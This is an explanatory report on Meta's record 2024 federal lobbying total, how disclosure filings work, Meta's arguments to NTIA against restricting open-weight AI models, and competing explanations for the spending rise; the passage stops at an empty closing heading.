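# Meta's record 2024 federal lobbying and its positions on AI and open-weight models

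## The 2024 total and what it counts

Meta reported about $24.4 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from about $19.3 million in 2023. This was its highest annual total since it began lobbying in Washington in 2009, according to Minkin's *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums*, an analysis for Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group that wants tighter rules for technology companies. Moore's *Meta Spends Record Lobbying Sum Amid TikTok Ban Debate* (2025) takes the same total from filings with the Senate, and Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025) also reports it.

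Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and developed Llama, the family of AI models it offered to the public in 2024. Its newer models are called Muse, and Meta (2026) describes one of them, Muse Wonder, as its first frontier model, meaning one at the level of the most capable systems.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines or modify it. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. Meta calls its Llama models "open source", a loose use of the phrase because their licence restricts some uses. In 2024 the company pressed the US government not to restrict open-weight models, and it listed AI among the issues in its lobbying reports. People therefore often cite Meta's lobbying total in arguments about AI policy, although it covers everything the company lobbied on, from tax to work visas.

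Meta's $24.4 million was a lot for one company to spend on lobbying, more than half of one percent of all federal lobbying in 2024. *2024's Top Lobbying Risers* (Moore, 2025) puts that total at $4.4 billion, using data from the research group OpenSecrets. The amount was very small relative to Meta's revenue of $164.5 billion for the year (Meta, 2025), about 15 cents in every $1,000.

### How a lobbying report works

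The figure comes from reports that Meta files under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), the 1995 law that requires organisations and firms to report their federal lobbying. The US House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains how the officials who administer the law interpret it. The guidance does not have the force of law, and the US Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcing the Act.

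Under the Act, a person is a lobbyist if they make more than one lobbying contact for an employer or client and spend at least a fifth of their time for it on lobbying over any three-month period. A contact can be a call, a letter, an email or a meeting, provided that the person on the other side is a "covered official". That category takes in members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, White House staff, the heads and other top officials of departments, political appointees further down, and generals and admirals. A company with a lobbyist on its own payroll, known as an in-house lobbyist, must register once its lobbying expenses pass $16,000 in a quarter. An outside firm must register separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. (Both thresholds date from January 2025 and rise with inflation. Neither matters much to a company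 of Meta's size.)

Each registered company then files a quarterly report, called an LD-2, within 20 days of the end of the quarter. It must include a "good faith estimate" of the company's lobbying spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Over four quarters, rounding can change the annual total by at most $20,000, which is negligible here. The estimate itself is much less exact, because the Act has no special record-keeping rules and a company complies if it has a reasonable system and follows it honestly. For example, a company can have professional staff track the share of their time spent on lobbying and apply the average to the budget, or it can report the whole budget of its Washington office and add outside lobbyists, events and trips. Two companies doing identical work could therefore report quite different sums, and comparing their totals would not show that the difference came from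 the method.

The filer also has to tick one of three accounting methods:

- **Method A** uses the LDA's own definitions of lobbying.
- **Method B** uses a section of the tax code for charities, so it is not open to Meta.
- **Method C** uses section 162(e) of the tax code, which governs the lobbying costs of businesses and trade associations.

Meta can therefore use Method A or Method C, and the choice affects what its total includes. Method C uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, which, unlike the LDA's, includes state lobbying and grassroots campaigns, in which a company urges the public to press legislators. A company that uses Method C may not subtract those amounts before it reports, although most readers will assume the total covers only federal lobbying. Method C also covers fewer executive-branch officials, which can lower the total. A company that chooses Method C must use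 it for the whole calendar year.

Meta indicates its accounting method only by ticking a box on line 14 of each report, and Issue One's tally leaves it out. Until someone looks at that line, it is unclear whether the $24.4 million covers only federal lobbying or also state and grassroots spending, which Method C includes. A change of method between 2023 and 2024 would also make the two years' totals hard to compare.

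In the rest of the form, the company lists each broad issue area by code, with a description of the specific issues, the parts of government it contacted and the names of the lobbyists who worked on that area. The form has no space for the amount spent on each area. Meta's filing for the first quarter of 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Lobbying Report*, 2025) lists ten areas, including trade, taxation, immigration, homeland security and the environment. AI is one item in a long list under computing. Any dollar amount for Meta's AI lobbying is a guess, because the filing gives a single expense figure for all ten areas and the company does not have to divide it.

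### Staff, outside firms and double counting

The total includes staff pay. U.S. House of Representatives guidance requires a company to count all the time its employees spend on lobbying, even if they are not legally lobbyists. If a chief executive flies to Washington to see a covered official, the company counts the ticket and a share of the executive's salary and benefits. It also counts a share of the salary and benefits of the research assistant who wrote the talking points.

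Meta's reported expenses also include the fees it pays outside lobbying firms. Each firm files its own report naming Meta as the client and giving its income from Meta, so the same dollars appear twice in the public record. The correct annual total is the sum of Meta's own four reports, without adding the firms' reported income.

Trade associations create a smaller overlap of the same kind. A company must ask each association it belongs to what share of its dues goes to lobbying, and must include that share in its own total. Meta lists well over a hundred associations and coalitions it worked with in 2025, including the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology groups, NetChoice and TechNet. Those associations report their lobbying too. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) adds companies and trade associations together to reach $41.8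 million for the first half of 2026, so it probably counts some money twice. The amount is probably small, since NetChoice and TechNet together reported only $500,000 in the second quarter.

Minkin counted 65 lobbyists for Meta in 2024, one for every eight members of Congress. Most of them were probably not Meta employees. A company's own report names only its in-house lobbyists, and Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 names 14. Issue One's *Big Tech Lobbies for a Seat at the Table* counted 85 Meta lobbyists in that quarter, which leaves about 70 at outside firms. Lobbyists at outside firms may also have other clients. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) notes that six big technology and AI companies used 307 lobbyists in early 2026, 30 of whom worked for firms representing at least two of the six. The headcount is a fair measure of how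 many people Meta can call on, but it is a poor measure of full-time effort and doesn't show how the money divides between salaries and fees.

### What the law leaves out

Public advertising is the largest obvious omission from the total. In an example from the House guidance, a company that wants a road built pays one firm to help produce a lobbying plan and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of producing the plan but not the media fees. Under the LDA's definitions, a company could spend several times its lobbying total on television and online advertising about a bill without increasing that total.

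Companies and lobbyists report political contributions on a separate form, filed twice a year, and these contributions can far exceed lobbying spending. Meta has set aside $65 million to help elect state officials friendly to AI in 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is more than two and a half times the lobbying spending it reported for 2024.

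The definition of a covered official also excludes most career civil servants in the departments, even senior ones. This may be the most important gap for AI policy. The Commerce Department was reviewing policy on open-weight models in 2024, and a meeting with its career staff would not in itself have been a lobbying contact.

### Why published totals differ, and how Meta compares

The news outlet Axios reviewed the same disclosures and reported that Meta spent $24.2 million in 2024, not $24.4 million. For the last quarter, it reported $5.5 million, compared with Minkin's $5.6 million. The most likely reason is that Axios seems to have cut figures off after the first decimal place, while others rounded them. For example, OpenAI spent $1.76 million in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, but Axios reports $1.7 million and Minkin $1.8 million. Cutting off four quarterly figures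 this way before adding them could easily produce a gap of $0.2 million. Amended filings could also explain the gap, since a company can correct a report after reporters have calculated their totals.

Some other gaps are too wide for this explanation. Axios reports $12.1 million for Google, while Minkin reports $14.8 million for its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube (Munis, 2026, *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*), so the total depends on which filers are included. Axios reports that Microsoft's spending rose to $9.5 million, while Minkin reports that it fell by about 2% to $10.4 million. It is safer to take all the figures in a comparison from one source, so the comparison here uses Axios's figures and percentages calculated from them.

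| Company | 2023 ($ million) | 2024 ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | +25% |
| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.6 | −1% |
| Google | 12.0 | 12.1 | +1% |
| ByteDance (TikTok's parent) | 8.7 | 10.2 | +17% |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | +6% |
| Apple | 9.6 | 7.7 | −20% |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.7 | more than sixfold |

Meta was already the biggest spender of the seven companies in 2023, and in 2024 it increased its spending by about $4.9 million, more than three times the increase of any other company in the table. Amazon's and Google's spending barely changed and Apple's fell, so a general rise in lobbying by the largest technology companies cannot explain Meta's increase. OpenAI's growth looks large only because it hired its first federal lobbyists in November 2023. Minkin's figures put Meta's increase slightly higher, at 27%, but both figures are about a quarter.

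### The record since 2024

Meta broke its 2024 record in 2025, when it spent $26.29 million, about 8% more. Bloomberg found that no other company in any industry spent as much, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta's $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 was its highest quarterly total up to then, passing the $7.6 million it spent in early 2024.

Some pages give Meta's 2025 lobbying total as its 2024 spending. PowerMap (2026), for instance, lists $26.29 million for 2024. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* gives $5.8 million for the third quarter of 2025 and $6.5 million for the fourth. Adding $8 million for the first quarter and about $6 million for the second brings the 2025 total to roughly $26.3 million. In January 2025, just after Meta filed its last report for 2024, Bloomberg Government and Moore both put the 2024 total at $24.4 million. Axios puts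 it at $24.2 million.

Meta spent roughly $19 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than the nearly $20 million it spent in the same months of 2025. It spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, about $900,000 less than a year earlier according to Munis, and nearly $6 million in the second, when Issue One counted 86 lobbyists. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, still the most of any Big Tech firm. Meta would need to spend about $5.4 million in the final quarter to pass its 2024 total, which it will do at its recent rate, and about $7.3 million to set another record. Its report for that quarter is due in January 2027.

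## What Meta asked the government to do about AI and open-weight models

Meta's lobbying reports list the subjects it raised with officials, but not what it wanted done about them. Its public statements are a better guide. The fullest one it made to the federal government in 2024 was a 48-page comment filed in March with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which was running the Commerce Department's review of open-weight models. (The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts written comments in a public proceeding, so this was not a lobbying contact.) In the comment, Meta asked the government to restrict open-weight models as little as possible. It wanted policy to focus on how companies develop AI and how people use it, whether or not the weights are public.

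### Why NTIA asked

Some members of Congress were already worried about open models. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, the first Llama model, only to approved researchers, but within days the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no one controls. That June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They complained that Meta seemed to have made no meaningful assessment of the risks before releasing the model (U.S. Senate, 2023). As an example, they said LLaMA had written a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, a request ChatGPT refused.

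The senators granted that open models let outside researchers find flaws and could stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they thought developers could respond to abuse more effectively by keeping control of a model, at least at that stage of the technology. The senators also asked whether Meta had a policy on when not to make a model public. In an interview excerpted in R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, policy analyst Adam Thierer called the letter a threat to open source.

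In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. In February 2024 NTIA published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency asked how the risks of open and closed models compare, whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, and whether the government should support or restrict their availability. It received 332 comments and drew on them in its report to the president that July, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely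 Available Model Weights* (2024).

### The argument from competition

Meta argued that developers around the world will build on American models if they can get them. It pointed to PyTorch, a free toolkit for building AI models that it released in 2016. More than 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch, and it had become the leading tool for AI research. Meta said that if American open models became a similar standard, they would spread American values and give the United States more say in how other countries govern AI.

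But rivals can also build on open-weight models. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) argued that countries with weaker models gain the most from free access to stronger ones. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to China partly to make it harder for Chinese labs to train large models. A lab that downloads an American model benefits from its training without needing the chips. Leading Chinese labs had already used Llama's architecture and training process to build models that performed about as well.

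Withers also gave part of the reply, which is that a rival that relies on American models may do less to develop its own. He suggested that while the American lead lasted, the government could encourage the release of models close to or slightly ahead of Chinese ones and discourage the release of the most advanced ones. This seems to me better than treating all open models alike, but it only works if the lead is real and officials can measure it.

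Meta also argued that American restrictions would leave the field to other countries, which it called the most severe risk in the debate. It listed competing models from Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba in China and from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. It also cited the export controls on encryption in early web browsers. The government later rolled back many of those controls.

This is a good argument against a broad ban but a much weaker one against a narrow rule. A restriction on models that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would not affect most open models. NTIA accepted that targeted restrictions might have fewer drawbacks than broad ones. It also pointed out that neither kind would remove the risks if other countries able to build such models kept releasing them.

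### The argument about safety

Meta argued that closed models give "an illusion of security" because their weights can leak too. It cited the March 2024 arrest of a man accused of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Meta added that when a closed model leaks, only its developer knows enough about it to limit the harm. It also argued that secrecy would achieve little because open models would catch up with closed ones anyway.

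Meta's evidence that open models were catching up with closed ones was weak. It said that Llama 2 beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks, but GPT-3 dated from 2020, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 a year before Meta filed its comment. Hugging Face, which runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, argued more convincingly that a comparable open model had followed every recent prominent closed one. Withers expected open models to take longer to catch up as training costs rose past $1 billion and the leading labs published less about their methods.

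A leak is also less certain than a release, and it may do less damage, because a thief may keep a stolen model private while anyone can download published weights. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off, as OpenAI told NTIA it had done to hackers linked to foreign governments. NTIA noted that those hackers had used a closed model even though open ones were available, which supports Meta's position.

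Meta also argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer. It had tracked dozens of bug reports and suggestions from developers since releasing Llama 2, and used them to improve its next models and safety tools. Researchers had found ways to trick an early chatbot, BlenderBot 2, into remembering false information, and Meta made the chatbot's successor more resistant to such tricks.

But Meta conceded that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches" as a software company can. It also knew of no technical way to regain control of weights after release that would work against a capable and determined opponent. Fixing the next version doesn't change the copies people already have. Researchers have found that anyone with a model's weights can undo its safety training cheaply and fairly easily.

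Withers explained a further weakness in the comparison with open-source software. With ordinary software, the main worry is that attackers will exploit a bug and harm its users, so it helps to have more people looking for bugs. With a powerful AI model, the user may be the attacker. People also cannot read a model's weights the way they read code, so access to the weights is less useful for finding faults.

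Outside testing does not always require open weights, either. Meta described a 2023 hacking convention where more than 2,500 people tested Llama 2 alongside models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI did not have to publish GPT-4's weights to take part. Public weights let researchers study how a model works in more depth, and without the developer's permission. I think this is the most convincing part of Meta's safety case, but it supports having some good open models and does not show that every powerful model should be open.

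Meta's last premise was that the government should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology and closed models. Its example was phishing emails, which criminals wrote long before language models existed and which do harm only when someone reads them and acts on them. Language models are also good at detecting phishing. Meta therefore preferred defences such as better authentication over limits on access to models.

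NTIA adopted the marginal-risk test and said commenters generally agreed with it. But it judged that help with phishing and similar deception might be the most significant near-term risk that open weights added to cybersecurity, which weakens Meta's use of phishing as an example. NTIA also warned against using the test to excuse an unsafe open model on the grounds that equally unsafe ones already exist. If each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, the increases could add up to a large risk.

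The test also requires evidence, but most research on what models can do uses models that are already public. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious danger might therefore appear only after release, when no one can recall the weights. Evidence of some harms already existed. People were using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, and the providers of closed models could block such requests more easily. But a restriction on large models would not have covered these image models, which were far smaller than the order's definition required.

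### What Meta wanted instead

From these premises Meta concluded that policy should concern the responsible development and use of all models, open or closed. It asked the government to:

- keep restrictions on open-weight models to a minimum;
- develop common standards for testing models and measuring their risks, through bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
- fund the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that planned to test leading models, and speed up its work with similar institutes abroad;
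- support bipartisan federal legislation that would set consistent standards and avoid fragmented rules across the country;
- promote open-source AI in foreign and trade policy, and oppose foreign rules that would force American companies to hand over technology.

Meta also asked the government not to "implement hard law at this time" and to build agreement around voluntary commitments and industry frameworks. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with its request for legislation if the legislation mainly supports common standards and prevents conflicting state rules, which is how Meta described it. Meta argued that required benchmarks would be premature until researchers agreed on how to measure risk. That was a fair description of the science in 2024, but Meta did not say how to judge when the science would be mature enough for binding rules, so the same argument could postpone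 them indefinitely.

Meta also objected to the executive order's use of computing power to measure risk. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations), and NTIA asked whether this threshold would be useful in the long term. Meta answered that computing power was a poor guide to whether a model added serious risk, because smaller models with further training on specialised data could be just as dangerous and the computing needed for a given ability was likely to fall.

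The threshold would not have covered any Llama model that Meta released in 2024. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word in the training data. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of those models, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By that rule, its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

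NTIA partly agreed with Meta. It noted that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks, but still thought computing power could serve as a first filter for models that deserved a closer look. Meta's argument could also be used to justify wider oversight, because if small models can be dangerous, the government may need to watch more models than the threshold covered. The question mattered much less in practice after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

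### What NTIA recommended, and who agreed with Meta

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the government not restrict the weights of these models for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude that restrictions were justified, or that they never would be. No model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet already did. A ban would also hinder the research needed to tell whether the risks were growing, and it could drive talent and investment abroad. NTIA warned that its findings offered little insight into future models, so its assessment of weapons risk shouldn't be applied to the far stronger models of 2026.

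It told the government to keep collecting evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. It wanted officials to track, among other things, how long open models take to match a new ability in a closed model, because that is how long officials have to act before the ability is permanently available to the public.

Meta got the result it wanted for the time being, but NTIA did not accept Meta's view that policy should disregard whether weights are public. The agency kept open the option of restricting future models, and it wanted the government to require audits of some closed models where it had the authority. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor and respond to many of the risks, which was a serious weakness in a plan that relied on noticing danger early.

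Other commenters shared much of Meta's position. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, opposed broad regulation based on speculative risks and argued that the First Amendment might limit what the government could restrict (CDT, 2024). It had also signed a joint letter to the Commerce Department with Mozilla, other civil society groups and academics. Hugging Face, which like Meta has a commercial interest in open models, argued that the risks of open-weight models were in most cases much like those of other software. It also thought that hostile governments would probably prefer to build their own models.

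These allies did not agree with Meta on everything. Hugging Face thought openness should include a model's training data and methods as well as its weights, while Meta opposed any requirement to share training data, partly on privacy grounds. CDT supported open models partly because they spread power among more people, but it noted that a large company can also use open source to strengthen its own position, as Google did with its mobile operating system and browser.

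### Zuckerberg's essay and military use

Zuckerberg made the case to a wider audience in an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook its closed rivals. He argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal them, and would mainly hurt the United States and its allies.

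He was also frank about Meta's own interests. Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it less than it would cost OpenAI. After years of building apps under Apple's rules, he also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology. Meta's support for openness could therefore change if its business did, though these motives don't make the policy arguments wrong.

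In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors (Clegg, 2024). The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was adapting it for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses. Meta was an investor in Scale AI (Fortune, 2024).

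This was a change of policy. According to NDTV, Meta's terms barred the use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage". Deccan Herald described the decision as an exception to those terms. NDTV reported that Meta was also making the models available to similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Days before the decision, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model, which Meta said it had not authorised. Until Meta changed its policy, the ban restricted American contractors that followed the licence but did little to prevent unauthorised use.

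### What Meta has released since

Meta wanted the government to leave it free to choose which models to release, and it never promised to release them all. "Not necessarily every model should be open sourced," it told NTIA, adding that a developer should weigh business needs as well as risks. Given the cost of training, Meta said, releasing a model might not make business sense at first, or ever. Meta had already held back Audiobox, which generates speech and other audio, because people could use it to imitate someone's voice.

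Meta has since used that freedom both to release model weights and to withhold them. In April 2025 it released the weights of two Llama 4 models. That July Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the first Muse model in April 2026. On 15 October Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

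AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) counts Muse Spark Open as the second open-weight Muse model, after the much smaller Glimmer. If that is right, Meta did not release the weights of the original Muse Spark. It also withheld the weights of Muse Wonder, which it launched three days before Muse Spark Open and says is more capable.

Even so, the open model is powerful, and nobody controls it. In 2024, Withers wrote that the largest models were impractical to run on consumer hardware. But according to AiSeek, Apple says that four of its desktop computers can together run Muse Spark Open at more than 36 tokens a second. Someone with that equipment can use the model without a cloud company that might notice misuse.

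Meta's claim for the model covers only American competitors, and Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) presents it as a response to Chinese ones. Chinese open models became strong rivals while American companies were free to publish theirs, so the lack of restrictions did not stop other countries from gaining ground. In 2024 Meta warned that other countries would fill the gap if the government kept American weights from the public, but an American company creates the same gap when it decides to keep its best model closed.

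## Explanations of the increase: staff pay, child-safety bills and TikTok

Few people who tried to explain Meta's record lobbying spending cited AI. Meta attributed the increase mainly to staff pay. Issue One blamed a fight against child-safety bills, and Sludge, a news site that covers money in politics, linked it to the law that could ban TikTok. Each explanation implies different timing, so Meta's quarterly spending is a useful test of all three.

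### Spending by quarter

| Quarter ($ million) | 2023 | 2024 | Rise, 2023 to 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 4.6 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| April–June | 4.9 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 5.8 | nearly 6 |
| July–September | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| October–December | 4.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 | 6.5 | due January 2027 |

Some of these figures come from subtraction or percentages, so they could be off by about $0.1 million. Issue One's *As Congress Debates Bipartisan Social Media Safeguards, Tech Giants Dig In* (2024) reports $7.64 million for the first quarter of 2024, up 66% from a year earlier, which implies about $4.6 million for the first quarter of 2023. Issue One's *As KOSA Prepares for the Senate Floor* (2024) reports $13.6 million for the first half of 2024, up 43%, and its *Big Tech companies pump more than $51 million into lobbying this year* (2024) reports $18.9 million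 for the first nine months. Axios (2023) reported $5.1 million for the third quarter of 2023. Adding that to the first-half 2023 figure implied by the 43% rise gives $14.6 million for the first three quarters, which matches Roll Call's *Top groups’ lobbying spending drops in divided Congress* (2023). The figures for the first three quarters of 2025 are from Axios (2025), a second Axios report from July 2025 and Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

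About $3 million of the $5.1 million rise came in the first quarter of 2024. If spending in that quarter had stayed at its 2023 level, Meta's annual total would have grown by about 11% instead of 27%. A good explanation of the record therefore has to account for that quarter in particular.

### Staff pay

In April 2024, Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told The Verge that the increase was "due principally to operating expenses", including a change in the timing of twice-yearly staff compensation and a higher share price (Feiner, 2024, *Meta had its biggest lobbying quarter ever*).

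Technology companies often pay staff partly in stock. If Meta values that stock at the current share price in its lobbying total, a lobbyist doing the same work adds more to the total when the price rises. Meta's share price more than doubled between March 2023 and March 2024.

Headcounts support Meta's account. Issue One's *Social Media Platforms Assemble Influence Army in D.C* (2024) counted 71 lobbyists for Meta in 2023. Minkin counted 65 in 2024, when Meta's lobbying spending rose by a quarter. Meta also seems not to have hired new outside firms that year. Moore's *Meta Bulks Up Lobbying Power to Head Off Possible Break Up* (2025) reports that Mehlman Consulting, hired in spring 2025, was Meta's first new lobbying firm in nearly two years.

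Outside firms' fees also look too small to explain the jump. Transformer's *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* found that Meta paid seven outside firms $315,000 to lobby for it in the first quarter of 2024. Meta had used 24 firms in 2023. If all 24 charged about as much on average as those seven, their fees would come to roughly $1.1 million a quarter, leaving $6.5 million of mostly in-house costs. On the same assumption, in-house costs were about $3.5 million a year earlier, so they would have risen by more than 80%. A rise that large is possible if stock made up most of staff pay, since the share price had doubled.

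Meta spent more in every quarter of 2024 than in the same quarter of 2023, so a change in the timing of a payment could not explain the increase alone. If Meta had only moved the payment, spending should have fallen in the quarter that lost it. There was also no earlier peak that the payment could have moved from. Meta's previous quarterly record was $5.4 million, in the last quarter of 2021, when the whistleblower Frances Haugen was revealing internal documents about harm to teenagers. The payment itself must have grown, or Meta must have spent more on something else.

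Meta's lobbying spending has peaked in the first quarter every year since 2024, whereas in 2023 the first quarter was the lowest of the year. First-quarter spending in 2025 was about 5% higher than in 2024 and about a third higher than the average of the three quarters that followed. In 2026 it fell by about 11% but was still about a fifth higher than in either of the next two quarters.

Spending that rises early each year is more consistent with a pay schedule than with a fight over one bill. But this pattern doesn't prove that pay was the cause, because Meta had other reasons to lobby hard in those months. In early 2025 it was dealing with a new president and Congress, and preparing for an antitrust trial that could have led to the company's breakup. Meta won the case, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in January 2026 that it would appeal, Axios reported. Also, if twice-yearly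 pay were the cause, spending might be expected to peak twice a year, but it peaked only once in 2024.

Roberts's explanation covered only the first quarter. If "principally" means more than half, Meta attributed at least $1.5 million to operating expenses, about 30% of the annual rise. Even if those expenses explain the whole first-quarter increase, $2.1 million of the annual rise remains unexplained, although a higher share price may have added to spending in later quarters too. Pay is the most convincing explanation of the peak, but Meta has not published the payroll figures that could confirm it.

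### Child-safety bills

Issue One argued that Meta was spending to keep Congress from protecting children online. The group was mainly concerned with the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. In January 2024 Zuckerberg apologised at a Senate hearing to parents whose children had been harmed by social media. Issue One accused him of directing Meta to fight for the status quo all the while. The group had a stake in the dispute because it had endorsed the bill.

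The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously in July 2023. A year later the Senate passed it 91 to 3, in a package with COPPA 2.0, an update to the law on children's online privacy. The House never voted on the package. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it "very problematic" and refused to let it move forward, according to Issue One, and it died when that Congress ended in January 2025. Alix Fraser, an Issue One vice president, told Minkin that the package failed because of money.

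Meta lobbied on these bills. Its report for the first quarter of 2024 named KOSA, as Feiner noted, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by Meta Platforms, Inc* lists KOSA and COPPA 2.0 among the bills in one outside firm's reports. Meta also had a strong motive. Axios (2024) expected the two bills to affect Meta more directly than any other technology company.

But a lobbying report doesn't show which side a company took, and Meta wanted a different child-safety law. On its political engagement page, Meta calls for app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app, which would put much of the burden on Apple and Google. Meta also complains there of a "patchwork" of laws but does not answer Issue One's accusation. The U.S. Senate's copy of Meta's report for early 2025 lists "federal parental approval" as an issue, so some of the company's child-safety lobbying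 may have been for legislation it wanted.

The timing only partly fits Issue One's explanation. KOSA was already before Congress in 2023, when Meta's spending hardly changed from quarter to quarter. In the third quarter of 2024, when the Senate passed the bill and the debate moved to the House, Meta spent less than in any other quarter that year. The explanation fits better for the second quarter, just before the Senate vote, and the fourth, when supporters made a final attempt to pass the bill. Those two quarters account for about $2 million of the annual rise, or about 40%, and not all of that necessarily went on child safety.

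It is unclear whether lobbying money stopped KOSA from becoming law. The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously despite Meta's record spending in the first half of 2024. Blocking it was easier in the House, where opponents needed to persuade only the few leaders who decide which bills get a vote.

KOSA had other problems in the House. A House committee approved an amended version in September 2024, but some Republicans feared that the bill would lead to censorship. Civil liberties groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, expected platforms to remove lawful posts to avoid liability. Axios (2024) reported in October that Congress was unlikely to pass much beyond spending and defence bills before its term ended. Lobbyists may have encouraged the objections, but critics also had their own reasons for them, which Fraser's one-word explanation leaves out.

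### The TikTok law

Sludge connected Meta's record first quarter with a bill to make ByteDance sell TikTok or face a US ban. Shaw (2024), in *Meta Shatters Lobbying Record as House Passes TikTok Ban*, noted that TikTok was the main competitor to Meta's Instagram. The House passed the bill in March 2024 and again in April as part of a foreign aid package, which then became law. When Meta reported its full-year total, Moore again mentioned the record alongside the TikTok debate, and added that Meta's lobbying had helped block content moderation bills at the end of the year.

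Roberts told The Verge that Meta did not lobby on the TikTok bill, and the company had earlier told The Washington Post that it had not lobbied on a ban. Meta's report for the quarter names neither the bill nor the aid package, and ProPublica's list for the outside firm also omits the bill. If Meta did lobby on the bill, it should have disclosed that.

Shaw found a possible hint in the report's homeland security entry, which covers data security, election integrity and misinformation. Critics of TikTok raised the same subjects. But the two passages Shaw quoted appear word for word in Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025, so they look like standard wording that the company reuses. (Washington was still arguing about TikTok then, so this does not settle the matter.)

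The quarterly figures are evidence against Sludge's explanation. Members of Congress introduced the bill in early March 2024, with less than four weeks of the quarter left. In the next quarter, when Congress finished passing it, Meta's spending fell by about 23% while ByteDance's rose by about 25%. Meta's spending has also peaked repeatedly in the first quarter, which is hard to attribute to a vote in 2024.

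The TikTok explanation is the weakest of the three, because Meta would have gained if TikTok disappeared whether or not it had lobbied.

### Winning over the new administration

Minkin presented the record as part of the technology industry's effort to get closer to President Trump. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft had each given $1 million to his inaugural committee, and Zuckerberg attended the inauguration. Michael Beckel, Issue One's research director, called the industry's lobbying part of a strategy "to curry favor with powerful politicians".

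This does little to explain the 2024 figure. Meta had spent $18.9 million, more than three-quarters of the year's total, by the end of September, before Trump won the election in November. The last quarter accounts for only about $0.9 million of the annual rise. Adding Meta's donation to the lobbying total would raise it by only 4%. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donated the same amount without a comparable increase in lobbying.

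The explanation fits early 2025 better. Meta hired a team from Mehlman that spring, two weeks before the FTC's case against Meta went to trial. The team included a former FTC liaison to Congress and, according to Moore, four former senior Republican staffers. Mehlman is a bipartisan firm, but the choice of team suggests that Meta had both the new Republican government and the antitrust case in mind.

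### AI in the coverage

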